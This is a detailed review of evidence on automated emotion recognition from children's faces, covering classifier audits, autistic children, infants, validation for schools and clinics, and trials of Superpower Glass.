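The most recent study, *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026), recorded 163 Dutch adults as they sat alone and relived 22 positive emotions by telling stories about times they had felt each one. Seventeen of the emotions went with at least one facial movement more often than the others did. The other five, including admiration and awe, had no distinctive movement. Most of the differences were small. People raised their chins in 74% of the clips about determination, but this was only 4% more likely than across all 22 emotions, so a raised chin barely helps to identify determination. The clearest case was amusement, where raised cheeks were 28% more likely.

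### Children in emotional situations

If each emotion has its own facial expression, as the basic emotion view holds, babies should show it most clearly, because they cannot yet put on an expression to suit other people. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers held one-year-olds' arms still, a common way to provoke anger. The babies made the predicted anger face 24% of the time, while 54% of them made the surprise face and 25% the joy face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the fear face and 37% the joy face.

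In another study, researchers frightened 11-month-olds in the United States, China and Japan with a growling toy gorilla head, and also restrained their arms. Observers judged from the babies' body movements that they were fearful or angry, but the babies made the same facial movements in both situations.

Barrett and colleagues still conclude that a baby's face, voice and movements together reliably signal distress, interest and arousal. In a 1983 experiment, researchers gave babies a cookie, took it away and interpreted the resulting scowls as anger. Members of the team later decided that such movements indicated general distress. This research would better support software that reported only "distressed" than software that chose between "angry", "afraid" and "sad".

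Older children behave similarly at home. In one study, videographers filmed families over four days, and coders marked situations that involved anger, such as squabbles with siblings, arguments over homework and refused requests. The children raised their voices in 42% of these situations, whined in about 21% and scowled in 16.2%. The coders inferred anger from the situation, so some of the children may not have been angry, and those who were could have scowled more often than 16.2% of the time. The same uncertainty applies to raised voices, which were still more than twice as common as scowls.

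Castro, Camras and colleagues filmed children aged 7 to 9 and their mothers discussing a conflict about homework, chores, bedtime or siblings. According to Barrett and colleagues, the facial expressions predicted for each emotion had low reliability and specificity. These discussions are closer to what a school counsellor deals with than photographs of children pretending to be angry, though they may be calmer than real arguments because they took place in a laboratory.

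### Hiding and exaggerating feelings

Two neural pathways control facial movement, one involuntary and one deliberate. Dawel and colleagues cite as evidence patients with brain damage, some of whom can smile on request but do not smile at something pleasant, while others have the opposite problem. In most people the two pathways work together, so a pure display of emotion is rare.

Children gradually learn to control what their faces show. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologist Carolyn Saarni gave schoolchildren a dull baby toy when they had reason to expect a better present. The youngest, especially the boys, tended to show their disappointment, while older children, especially girls, were more likely to look pleased. A facial expression classifier could correctly label an older girl's expression "happy" even though she was disappointed with the present.

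Children can also exaggerate how they show a feeling to get what they want. The researchers who filmed families at home suggested that children choose behaviour that helps them reach a goal, and that a whine gets a parent's attention more effectively than a scowl. A child who wants something therefore has little reason to rely on a scowl.

A child's expression therefore depends on who is watching as well as on what the child feels. A pupil who works alone at a laptop, as pupils did with 4 Little Trees, has nobody to smile at and may look blank while enjoying the task. In a classroom, the same pupil may smile to fit in. Adults may hold back their expressions when a camera is running, even if they know nobody else is in the room. Manokara and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no distinctive face for some emotions.

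Masking is a particular problem for distress screening because pupils who want to hide their distress can do so with their faces as well as in a questionnaire.

### A pilot study after the 2011 earthquake

Only a few studies have compared software readings of children's faces with the children's own reports. In *Association between facial expression and PTSD symptoms among young children*, Fujiwara, Mizuki and colleagues (2015) studied whether software could detect emotional numbing, a symptom of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that young children find hard to describe. The children were aged 6 to 8 and came from two preschools in a Japanese coastal city affected by the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

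Each child watched two minutes of nature scenes and then two minutes of the comedy *Mr. Bean* while a laptop camera filmed them. FaceReader, a commercial program, calculated how much of the time each child looked happy, sad, neutral and so on. Parents filled in a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms. The researchers filmed 35 children and got usable recordings during both clips for 23 of them.

To check the software, the study compared its readings during the comedy with the children's own ratings. Among nine children who had not experienced trauma, the readings matched the ratings well, with correlations of 0.98 for happiness and 0.96 for sadness. Among 25 children who had been through the disaster, the readings did not track the ratings, with correlations of −0.27 for happiness and 0.03 for sadness.

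There are too few children to establish this pattern, which would be serious if it were real, because the readings would fail for the children a screening programme most needs to find. Even the figure of nine children without trauma is doubtful. The paper gives a correlation of −0.94 between neutral faces and amusement, with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association) of 0.063. With nine children, the p-value would be about 0.0002. With four, the p-value equals one minus the size of the correlation, and all three results for this group fit that rule. The check on children without trauma therefore seems to rest on four of them. With so few, a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with almost anything from no association to a perfect one.

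The group of 25 is also small. For sadness, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.42, which includes the 0.31 found in studies of adults. For happiness, it runs from about −0.60 to 0.14, which may mean the link is weaker than in adults. Neither result can show that trauma caused the mismatch. The study's conclusion calls for larger samples.

In the main analysis, children with more PTSD symptoms looked neutral for more of the comedy (p = 0.049), which the researchers took as a possible sign of numbing. This result is hard to interpret because these children reported being about as amused as the others. If their answers were accurate, their faces did not show their amusement, and software that labelled them "neutral" would have been wrong about how they felt. FaceReader also classed the children's faces as sad for 36% of the nature scenes, which showed clouds, waterfalls and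 flowers. It seems more likely that the software mistook many resting faces for sad ones than that the children were sad that often.

### Autistic children

Autistic children's expressions often differ from those of other children, but in more than one way. *New Technologies as Promising Tools for Assessing Facial Emotion Expressions Impairments* (Briot, Pizano and colleagues, 2021) reviews 20 research reports that used software or motion capture to measure the expressions of autistic and non-autistic people. In the largest study of spontaneous expressions, 124 autistic and 41 non-autistic people aged 6 and over watched funny videos. The autistic group showed less joy on average, but one subgroup expressed little and another expressed a great deal. Correcting the software for an "autistic style" would therefore make its emotion labels more accurate for some autistic children and less accurate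 for others.

Several studies found that autistic children's faces move differently from those of non-autistic children. In one study of 9- to 14-year-olds who copied expressions from videos, autistic children's faces were less symmetrical, and their expressions varied less in intensity. In another, the amount of facial movement varied with the emotion being copied in non-autistic children but not in autistic children, whose movements were also jerkier and briefer. When researchers asked 36 autistic and 157 non-autistic children to make faces, the autistic children's expressions were more ambiguous, and the algorithm confused their anger with joy more often. A therapist relying on such an algorithm could think that an angry child was enjoying the session.

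These studies examined expressions made on request, and most included few girls. Most participants whose intellectual ability the review describes had no intellectual disability, though one small study included children with developmental delays. The findings provide little evidence about autistic children who don't speak, the group therapists might most want help with.

The child's own report may also be unreliable. Alexithymia, or difficulty recognising and describing one's own feelings, is common among autistic people. In a study of 17 autistic and 17 non-autistic children, those with more alexithymia showed fewer negative expressions and more neutral ones, while the number of autistic traits made no difference. A child with a neutral face may therefore have a feeling they can't name, and asking them may not reveal it either.

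Non-autistic people often misread autistic expressions. Briot and colleagues cite research in which non-autistic people struggled to tell an autistic person's sad face from an angry one. Strangers also judge autistic people less favourably on their non-verbal behaviour and are less willing to get to know them, which can lead to fewer friendships and more bullying at school.

Emotion recognition software can repeat people's misreadings of autistic children's faces, because classifiers learn from observers' labels. If non-autistic raters label an autistic child's sad face "angry", a model trained on that label will learn the mistake, and a test that uses the same raters will count it as correct. Having autistic people or the child's family label the images might help, though they would still be guessing at what the child felt.

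More detailed measurement can at least better describe how autistic and non-autistic expressions differ. *Mismatching Expressions* tracked many points on the face instead of asking software to name an emotion. It found that autistic expressions can look more or less intense than non-autistic ones depending on the part of the face. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. A single score for "how angry" a face looks would hide these differences.

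### Whether context, voice or repeated readings close the gap

Knowing what has just happened makes it much easier to tell what a person feels from their expression. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* studied tennis players after individual points. After won points, the intensity of a player's positive feelings correlated with positive expressions at 0.58. After lost points, the correlation between negative feelings and negative expressions was 0.64. These correlations are about twice the average in the pooled studies. They compare each player with themselves, so a player who rarely shows emotion doesn't lower them.

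The researchers could already infer from the score whether a player's feeling was likely to be pleasant or unpleasant, so they needed the face only to judge how strong it was. A teacher who has just returned a bad mark has similar context, which a classroom camera usually lacks. Tennis players during a match also have fewer reasons than pupils to hide their frustration.

Software can use some context. The system in *Context Matters*, for example, compared a student's actions with those of classmates. But the researchers checked it against experts' labels, so the study can't show whether context brought the output any closer to what the students felt.

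Analysing voice as well as faces is promising, since children at home raised their voices far more often than they scowled. But children also shout when they are excited or playing, and the software has no speech to analyse when an upset child goes quiet. *Automatic Emotion Recognition in Children with Autism* (Landowska, Karpus and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that used faces, speech and physiological signals. It reports that every channel was prone to disturbance, and that information from a channel could be missing for a time or permanently. Adding a sensor helps when one channel fails and another still works, but it helps less when a child deliberately keeps both face and voice calm.

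Averaging repeated scores reduces random error but not an error that recurs in every score. Suppose that software scores a child's anger from 0 to 100 and that random error typically shifts a score by 20 points. Averaging 100 independent scores reduces this error to 2 points, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. If the child also frowns while reading and this adds 15 points every time, the average is still 15 points too high, but now looks more certain. The scores from a lesson are also far from independent, since one frame looks much like the next.

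Comparing a child with their own usual score would remove the 15 points, which is one advantage of the tennis study's method. This comparison works only while the child's habit stays constant. A child may frown more in mathematics than in art, or smile more when a particular teacher is watching, so a baseline from one lesson may not suit another lesson or the therapy room.

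## How often the systems misread children

Even when a child's face shows what the child feels, software can misread the expression, for instance by labelling a fearful face "surprised". Researchers measure how often this happens by running the software on labelled photographs or videos and comparing its answers with the labels.

### Five models on four sets of photographs

The broadest test on children, an audit by Hallmen and colleagues, covers five free expression classifiers: EmoNet, EmotiEffLib, DDAMFN++, OpenFace 3.0 and LibreFace. All five were trained on AffectNet, a large collection of photographs of mostly adult faces. The researchers found no record that any had been trained on a collection of children's faces.

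The four sets of child photographs differ in how tightly the photographers controlled the children's expressions. RaFD (80 pictures, ages 8 to 12) shows children posing in a studio and facing the camera. ChildEFES (158 pictures, ages 4 to 6) mixes posed and spontaneous expressions. NIMH-ChEFS (533 pictures, ages 10 to 17) includes children looking away, and CAFE (1,192 pictures, ages 2 to 8) includes open and closed mouths. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each model's answer matched the label. The last column is for AffectNet's own test photographs, which mostly show adults.

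| Model | RaFD | ChildEFES | NIMH-ChEFS | CAFE | AffectNet (adults) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoNet | 96 | 76 | 67 | 63 | 59 |
| EmotiEffLib | 95 | 70 | 69 | 64 | 68 |
| DDAMFN++ | 96 | 74 | 58 | 64 | 64 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 89 | 60 | 48 | 49 | 56 |
| LibreFace | 66 | 53 | 68 | 58 | 44 |

Four of the five models did very well on the studio pictures. On CAFE, all five scored 2 to 17 points below the 66% that untrained adults reach on the same photographs.

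The last column shows that EmoNet and LibreFace did better on CAFE than on the adult photographs, DDAMFN++ did equally well, and the other two did worse. The adult test is a little harder because it includes contempt as an eighth category. Still, much of the drop from RaFD to CAFE probably comes from using photographs taken outside a studio, which would affect adults too. Hallmen and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not isolate the effect of age.

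*Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) trained three networks on AffectNet and tested them on posed, front-facing photographs of children and adults. The F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, averaged 0.74 to 0.78 across emotions for children and 0.83 to 0.84 for adults. The networks did somewhat worse on children under near-ideal conditions, though the photographs of children and adults came partly from different collections.

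The networks often labelled children's sad and angry faces "neutral", and fearful ones "surprised". In a school that screens for distress, the "neutral" error matters more, because it makes an unhappy child look fine.

Gaya-Morey and colleagues tried three remedies: giving under-represented ages more weight in training, training the network to estimate age as well, and supplying the age as an input. These helped with elderly faces, but the children's average changed by only −0.02 to +0.04, and none reduced the confusion of fear with surprise. A computer program estimated the ages used in training, and it is typically off by about five years on standard tests. An error of that size matters much more for a six-year-old than for a forty-year-old.

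### An open mouth labelled as surprise

The main error in the audit was misreading faces with open mouths. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on CAFE was 46% for open-mouth faces and 69% for closed-mouth ones. "Surprise" made up 65% of the wrong answers on open-mouth faces. The models labelled 56% of fearful faces "surprise" and 38% "fear".

The error grew with the size of the jaw drop (action unit 26). In the third of pictures with the weakest jaw drop, the models answered "surprise" 7% of the time on average. This rose to 21% in the middle third and 51% in the top third. LibreFace, one of the five models, measured the jaw drop, and OpenFace's measurements gave a similar correlation. No human coder checked the measurements. Pupils often open their mouths in class when they talk, yawn or read aloud.

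The gap between 46% and 69% overstates the problem because the open-mouth and closed-mouth groups contain different expressions. In *The Child Affective Facial Expression (CAFE) set*, LoBue and Thrasher (2015) report photographing every expression with the mouth open and closed, except surprise, which they photographed only with the mouth open. Hallmen and colleagues, however, state that CAFE's surprised faces all have closed mouths.

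The audit's own averages suggest that it put these pictures in the wrong group. CAFE has 482 open-mouth pictures of the other expressions, 607 closed-mouth pictures and 103 pictures of surprise. The average accuracy over all the pictures was 59.5%. If the surprised faces count as closed, the two group averages combine to

(482 × 46% + 710 × 69%) / 1,192 = 59.7%,

and if they count as open, to

(585 × 46% + 607 × 69%) / 1,192 = 57.7%.

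Only the first result fits, even after allowing for rounding. Models that overuse the label "surprise" should do well on pictures of surprise, so putting those pictures in the closed-mouth group would raise that group's average.

The audit also made a comparison using only the six expressions that appear in both groups, which avoids the problem. The gap was then 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

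Untrained adults show a similar gap. They chose the intended label for 70% of closed-mouth faces and 56% of open-mouth ones, based on averages of LoBue and Thrasher's figures for the same six expressions. They labelled 86% of neutral faces "neutral" when the mouth was closed, but only 40% when it was open. They recognised 42% of the fearful faces, close to the models' 38%. So part of the problem is that the pictures are ambiguous. But these adults, like the software, saw only still photographs, whereas a teacher can usually hear whether a child with an open mouth is talking.

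Researchers can introduce the same error when they select training pictures. *Deep Adaptation of Adult-Child Facial Expressions by Fusing Landmark Features* (Witherow, Samad and colleagues, 2023) used 707 CAFE pictures, in which children had open mouths for surprise and closed mouths for every other expression. A classifier could do well on these pictures by learning that an open mouth means surprise, and a test on similar pictures would not reveal the mistake.

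### Ethnicity, skin tone and gaze

The five models averaged 61% on CAFE's White children, 60% on its Black children and 53% on its South Asian children. The South Asian result comes from only 10 children, with about eight pictures each, so for any one model the 8-point gap with White children amounts to six or seven photographs. Hallmen and colleagues call the finding exploratory (p = 0.02). They also compared results by mouth position, gaze, gender and age, and making several comparisons raises the likelihood that one will look significant by chance.

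The errors on South Asian children differed from the open-mouth error. Of the wrong answers, 43% were "surprise", 20% "disgust" and 15% "anger". Hallmen and colleagues suggest that AffectNet and similar collections contain too few South Asian faces. This is plausible but untested. A study with one picture per child would need about 600 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 61% and 53%.

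According to the audit, skin tone does not explain the errors, because accuracy was almost identical for Black and White children. But the audit used CAFE's ethnicity labels and did not measure skin tone. LoBue and Thrasher photographed every child in CAFE with the same overhead lighting and off-white background, so accuracy could still differ between the groups in a dim classroom or against a bright window.

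Where the child looked made a smaller difference. In a comparison based on 52 children in NIMH-ChEFS, accuracy was 6 points lower when the child looked away from the camera. Pupils in class seldom look at the camera, so this drop would apply to most classroom images. Accuracy did not fall for either gender or at most ages.

### Children who are not posing

The models did much worse on LIRIS-CSE, a set of video clips of children's spontaneous reactions, sorted into six emotions. Always answering "happy" would match the label for 34% of the clips. The five models scored 30% to 42%, even though the researchers reported the best of several time windows for each model.

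Clips in the second video set, EmoReact, can show several emotions at once. Hallmen and colleagues evaluated the models on this set using the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random clip that shows an emotion than to a random clip that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models averaged 0.54 to 0.62 across the emotions and detected only happiness appreciably better than chance.

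These clips resemble classroom or therapy footage more than posed photographs do. Most frames show a neutral face or a face between expressions. Each clip has a single label, but the models analyse frames one at a time. Hallmen and colleagues conclude that software for video needs to model how an expression unfolds, though they did not test any software that does this.

Valence scores also got worse, but not because of the children's age. EmoNet's valence scores agreed with human ratings at 0.68 on AffectNet, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement fell to 0.22 on the children in EmoReact and to 0.21 on a collection of adult videos. The scores seem to get much worse when recording conditions change, whatever the person's age.

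There is less evidence on autistic children. *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* cites a test in which facial expression classifiers had limited accuracy on recordings of autistic children, while similar networks were much more accurate on adult data.

### Infants

The maker of Baby FaceReader 9 trained it on about 15,000 images of infants, so it should not have the errors that come from training on adult faces. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* compared the program with human observers on 289 videos, each about two minutes long, of 58 babies facing their mother, their father or a stranger. The observers labelled each moment positive, negative or neutral.

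The program's valence score separated positive moments from the rest with an AUC of 0.81. It was worse at telling negative moments from neutral ones, with an AUC of 0.58 when calculated video by video and 0.49, no better than guessing, when the researchers pooled all the moments. Two people who coded the same videos had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99, but they had the advantage of hearing the sound and seeing the adult.

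At the best cut-off for separating negative from neutral moments, the program correctly flagged 54% of the negative ones and wrongly flagged 48% of the neutral ones. Neutral moments outnumbered negative ones by nearly 13 to 1, so only about 8% of the flagged moments would have been negative, compared with 7% of moments picked at random.

The valence formula may be part of the problem, because it averages several muscle movements and counts parted lips towards both the positive and the negative score. Single movements worked better. Raised lip corners alone separated positive moments from the rest with an AUC of 0.86, and lowered brows separated negative moments from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.79. The infant study *Facial affect and arousal as a complement to gaze measures* has since added these two movements to its analysis alongside the valence score. *Evaluating Open-Source Solutions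 for Computerized Inference of Infant Facial Affect* (2026) suggests that the free program PyAFAR may also benefit from action units that better capture the infant forehead and mouth opening.

Baby FaceReader returned no reading for 15% of the moments, while the human coders were unable to see the face in less than 1% of them. The share without a reading rose from 6% at four months of age to 26% at eight months, when babies turned their heads more.

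*AI-Based Facial Emotion Analysis in Infants During Complimentary Feeding* used OpenFace but cited the 0.81, which came from a different program, as evidence that "similar methods" capture infant expressions reasonably well. The figure also does not cover that other program's negative scores. A school makes the same mistake if it accepts a supplier's figures from a different product or age group.

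### Vision-language models

Tests of vision-language models on children's faces are hard to find, perhaps partly because of privacy. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the pictures to the company that runs it, and Hallmen and colleagues never uploaded their child photographs.

On other faces, accuracy depends heavily on how clear the expressions are. eMHIC's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?* reports that GPT-4o scored 86%, Gemini 2.0 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74% on a standard set of posed faces. The models labelled fear as surprise in 36% to 52% of cases, so this confusion is not limited to children or to older classifiers. *Evaluating the robustness of specialized and general-purpose facial expression recognition systems* tested both vision-language models and specialised ones on four other sets. Average accuracy was about 74% on the two easiest sets and 36% on the hardest. The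 vision-language models tended to choose "happy" and often missed fear, disgust and anger almost entirely.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) traces these models' errors partly to their training data. Some emotions are rare in pictures from the web, so the models tend to mislabel them as more common ones. The models can also process only a limited number of video frames at once, which makes changing expressions hard to follow.

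Engagement ratings have a similar problem. When Goyal and colleagues tested five models on webcam clips of single students, the models gave the same engagement rating 85% to 100% of the time. Their agreement with the human labels never rose above 0.10, barely better than chance. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but they would need to be tested on children before a school relied on them.

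### Where the 90% figures come from

Papers and brochures often report accuracy of about 90%. These figures can be correct and consistent with the audit because they come from easier tests.

Some accuracy figures come from posed faces. Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019), in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, cite 90% for version 4 of FaceReader and report 80% from their own test of version 7. That test used recordings of 80 young adults who practised copying reference pictures in a mirror and repeated any expression that did not match well enough. The 96% that two models achieved on the children in RaFD also comes from posed faces.

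Other figures come from choosing the clearest pictures. Washington, Kalantarian and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Digital Therapy for Developmental Pediatrics Using Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, collected images through a phone game for autistic children. The parent holds the phone to their forehead, and the camera records the child acting out the emotion on the screen. They trained a classifier on nearly 40,000 labelled frames from the game, plus existing image collections, and tested it on CAFE.

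| CAFE pictures in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 1,192 | 67% |
| The 789 that at least 60% of adults labelled as intended | 79% |
| The 233 that at least 90% of adults labelled as intended | 90% |

The first two figures are averages of the accuracy for each emotion, and the third is the share of all answers that were correct. Training on the existing collections alone gave 53% on the full set, so adding the children's frames helped considerably. But 189 of the 233 clearest pictures show happy or neutral faces and none shows fear, so the 90% figure does not show whether the classifier would recognise a frightened child.

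A system can also score high because it was trained and tested on the same collection. Washington and colleagues left such results on CAFE out of their comparison. When the same children appear in both the training and test pictures, a network can learn what individual children look like. Hallmen and colleagues avoided this by testing on children whose pictures they had not used for training. EmotiEffLib still reached 91% on CAFE after they trained a new classifier head on other CAFE children.

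This is far above the 66% that untrained adults manage, possibly because of how the photographers worked. One photographer modelled each expression for the children to copy and prompted them to adjust it, for example by showing their teeth. The children stuck out their tongues for open-mouth disgust. A new head can learn to link tongues with disgust in CAFE. Adults who had never seen the collection would not know about this link, and it may not hold elsewhere.

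### Refitting the classifier head

Retraining a model's head, the final part that assigns the emotion label, is still the most promising way to reduce errors on children. In the simplest version of the experiment, researchers trained a new head on photos of 108 children from the CAFE dataset and tested it on photos of 46 others. Accuracy rose from 48–66% to 75–91%, depending on the model.

Hallmen and colleagues then trained heads on AffectNet's adults combined with children from all four sets, giving each child's picture ten times the weight of an adult's. Accuracy was 21 to 27 points higher on CAFE and 13 to 28 points higher on NIMH-ChEFS than with a head trained only on adults. On adults, it was at most 1.5 points lower. Retraining also reduced the open-mouth error. With EmotiEffLib, accuracy on open-mouth faces rose from 49% to 85%, and the share mislabelled "surprise" fell from 38% to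 7%.

Refitting on 10 to 25 children, with about eight pictures each, produced most of the gain on CAFE. This small number is enough because the refit adjusts only the last layer.

To test whether the repair carries over to other children, the researchers trained heads on three of the child sets and tested them on the fourth. The average gain was only 5 points for DDAMFN++, 4 for OpenFace and about zero for EmotiEffLib. EmoNet and LibreFace got worse, and LibreFace lost 18 points on NIMH-ChEFS. The features for the same expression shift in a different direction in each collection, so boundaries that suit one set of children are in the wrong place for another.

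These experiments also do not show whether refitting helps with spontaneous behaviour in video, because they all used photographs. Children in a lesson or therapy session are not told which expression to make, so people would have to label the recordings before refitting a system on them. Valence scores are harder to correct, because no dataset of children has the detailed valence labels that exist for adults.

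### What a school or clinic would have to test

Accuracy varies so much between datasets that a school or clinic needs accuracy figures for its own children, cameras and rooms. Hallmen and colleagues call for validating systems on the target population before any use. Their paper doesn't set out a protocol, but the results above suggest most of what one would contain.

Test recordings should come from ordinary lessons or therapy sessions, including moments when children talk, look down or turn away. The test should count how often the software gives no reading, separately for each emotion and each group of children. Otherwise the error rate covers only the faces that were easy to analyse.

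People then need to label the recordings without seeing the software's output. In the infant study, coders trained until their agreement with a senior coder passed 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The senior coder then independently labelled 15% of the videos, and agreement was 0.83 at four months and 0.92 at eight months. Simple labels such as positive, negative and neutral keep the work manageable, because detailed coding of facial muscles can take up to two hours per minute of video, according to Skiendziel and colleagues. At that rate, two minutes from each of 25 children would take 100 hours.

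Such labels can only show whether the software recognises expressions. To check a supplier's claim that it detects feelings or distress, the school also needs the children's own accounts or a counsellor's interviews, though both are limited for children who cannot describe how they feel.

If the school retrains the final part of the model (its head) on 25 children, it has to test the model on different children. It should also compare the results with those of a program that always gives the most common answer, as the audit did with a program that always answered "happy". The school should calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each emotion, because a system can do well on happy and neutral faces and still miss nearly all the fearful ones.

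The number of children matters more than the number of images, because pictures of one child resemble one another. If *N* children supply *m* images each, and the errors on two images of the same child have a correlation of *r*, the images carry about as much information as

*Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With 25 children, eight images each and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 images are worth about 65. With 1,000 images per child, the 25,000 images are worth only about 83, so filming the same children for longer adds little.

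Distress screening needs the largest sample. In the hypothetical school described earlier, the software flagged 40 of the 50 distressed pupils among 1,000. That gives an estimated sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would require about 250 distressed pupils, or roughly 5,000 pupils in total at the same rate of distress. Someone would also have to assess the unflagged pupils. With only five distressed pupils from a particular ethnic group, the estimate for that group would be almost useless.

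Few schools could estimate the software's error rate alone. Schools could pool their results if their pupils, cameras and software were similar enough, or an education authority could require the supplier to pay for an independent test. A clinic with 30 clients could not estimate an error rate for all the children it might treat, but it could check the software on each child. The therapist would write down their observations over several sessions before looking at the output, and stop using the software for any child whose labels often disagreed with the notes.

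Any change to the software or the camera position would also invalidate the results, so the school would need notice of every software update and would have to repeat at least part of the test.

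## Benefits and risks in therapy

The case for emotion inference looks strongest in therapy, where EU law allows some medical uses. Some children in therapy cannot say what they feel, and a therapist who works with one child at a time can check the software by watching the child. The risks depend on whose emotions the software estimates and who receives the result. Smart glasses can label other people's expressions for an autistic child. Therapy robots and training apps can label the child's own expressions for a therapist or parent, and other programs score what a child says for signs of poor wellbeing.

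### Glasses that label other people's faces

Superpower Glass runs on Google Glass, smart glasses with a built-in camera and a small display. When the software detects one of eight emotions on the face of someone the child is looking at, the display shows an icon and an automated voice names the emotion, according to MobiHealthNews' *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa*. A wrong label misinforms the child about another person's feelings. If a father frowns in concentration over a jigsaw and the glasses label him angry, the child may think they have done something wrong. The father can correct this right away, but only if he knows what the child saw.

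In the main trial, Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford randomly assigned 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 to one of two groups, according to Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019). All the children were already receiving applied behaviour analysis (ABA), a common autism therapy in which children practise skills in small steps and are rewarded for progress. Forty also used the glasses, and the other 31 continued with ABA alone. The researchers asked families to use the glasses for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks, mostly in games or conversations with a parent.

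The trial had four main outcomes, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 for each. Only one met this threshold. On the social skills part of the Vineland scale, a standard measure of everyday functioning, the children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others (p = 0.005). The reported uncertainty implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 7.8 points. The estimated gain is about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the scale's standard deviation of 15 in the general population. Results on the other three outcomes, a second measure of social skills and two tests of recognising emotions, also favoured the glasses but missed the threshold. The trial therefore did not establish that the glasses improved emotion recognition, the skill they were meant to teach.

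The Vineland scores came from parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses. Furfaro (2019) reports in *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* that Rebecca Jones of Weill Cornell Medicine has found that taking part in research changes parents' ratings even when their child gets no treatment. The researchers could have reduced this problem by giving the control group glasses that showed no emotions.

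Furfaro also reports that 19 children left the study before the six weeks ended and another 16 before the end of the follow-up. Six weeks after the treatment, the gain on the Vineland scale had disappeared. Since about half of the children had left by then, it is hard to tell how much the gain really faded.

On average, families used the glasses for roughly four hours in total, about half the recommended time. Experts recommend 20 hours of ABA a week, according to HealthExec's *AI-driven wearable acts as social guide for children with autism*. Voss and colleagues described the gain as comparable to that from standard therapy. If four hours with the glasses produced this gain, they would be a cheap way to help families who cannot get a therapist. However, parents' expectations could also produce a gain of this size after so little use.

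The trial's independence is another concern. Stanford licensed the glasses exclusively to Cognoa, a company founded by Dennis Wall, one of the researchers. According to Medical Xpress, several of the researchers disclosed patents and financial ties to Cognoa. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, told Furfaro that the study was "basically science's use as a marketing exercise".

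Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubted that the glasses target the right problem. In her view, most autistic children can recognise an emotion but do not know how to interpret it in context or how to respond. Her view fits the evidence that a face alone does not reliably show what someone feels.

An earlier home pilot, which had no control group, looked more encouraging. *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* reports that 12 of 14 families noticed more eye contact. The children's improvement did not correlate significantly with how long they had kept the glasses, which ranged from 4 to 19 weeks. The paper suggests that the glasses may work equally well however long children use them. The same pattern would appear if the glasses had no effect and parents simply gave better ratings at the end. With 14 children, a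 correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a real link between duration and improvement.

The randomised trial did not show whether the emotion labels helped, since the glasses might have worked by prompting children to face the other person. Stanford designed a follow-up trial to tell these explanations apart. Twenty children aged 4 to 8 were to use one of two versions of the software for four weeks, one aimed at facing people and the other at recognising emotions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* lists this trial as terminated.

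Wall's laboratory has also planned a much larger trial of GuessWhat, the phone charades game that supplied training images for Washington and colleagues' classifier. According to the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2023), the trial is to enrol 1,000 participants, and autistic children aged 3 to 12 are to play with a parent for eight weeks. The main outcome is again the parents' rating on the Vineland scale, and the parents will again know which group their child is in. The trial had not begun recruiting when the record was last updated in May 2025.

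### Teaching emotions without reading anyone's face

There is more evidence from other technologies that autistic people can learn to recognise expressions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Information Technology-Based Intervention on the Socio-Emotional Competence of Individuals with Autism*, pooled 20 results from training with apps, virtual reality, robots and computer programs. Emotion recognition improved by an average of 0.81 standard deviations, conventionally a large effect. But the results varied widely, and eight of the 20 were not statistically significant. A test for publication bias also suggested that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished (p = 0.006), so the true average is probably smaller.

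A more recent experiment, *Assessing the effectiveness of multi-session online emotion recognition training in autistic adults* (Reed, Bastiani and colleagues, 2025), analysed results from 184 adults who identified as autistic. One group practised naming the emotions on computer-generated faces, while the control group did a similar task, naming the colours of rectangles. Both groups got feedback after each answer. After four sessions, scores on a 48-picture test had risen by 14 percentage points (about seven more correct answers) in the emotion group and by 2 points in the control group. The improvement carried over to a face that the participants had not trained on, and it was smaller but still present two weeks later.

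As with posed photographs, higher scores on these pictures do not show that participants got better at reading real people's feelings, though some reported better social interactions. The experiment did not include children, but it shows that a program can teach the standard expressions without a camera or inferring anyone's emotions, which avoids the errors and privacy risks of emotion recognition.

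### Robots and apps that label the child

Therapists use social robots with autistic children partly because many of these children seem to find robots more predictable than people. An adult usually controls the robot. Emotion inference could let the robot adapt by itself, for example by starting a song when the child seems bored. The therapist could then pay more attention to the child. EMBOA, a European research project, studied whether this is feasible.

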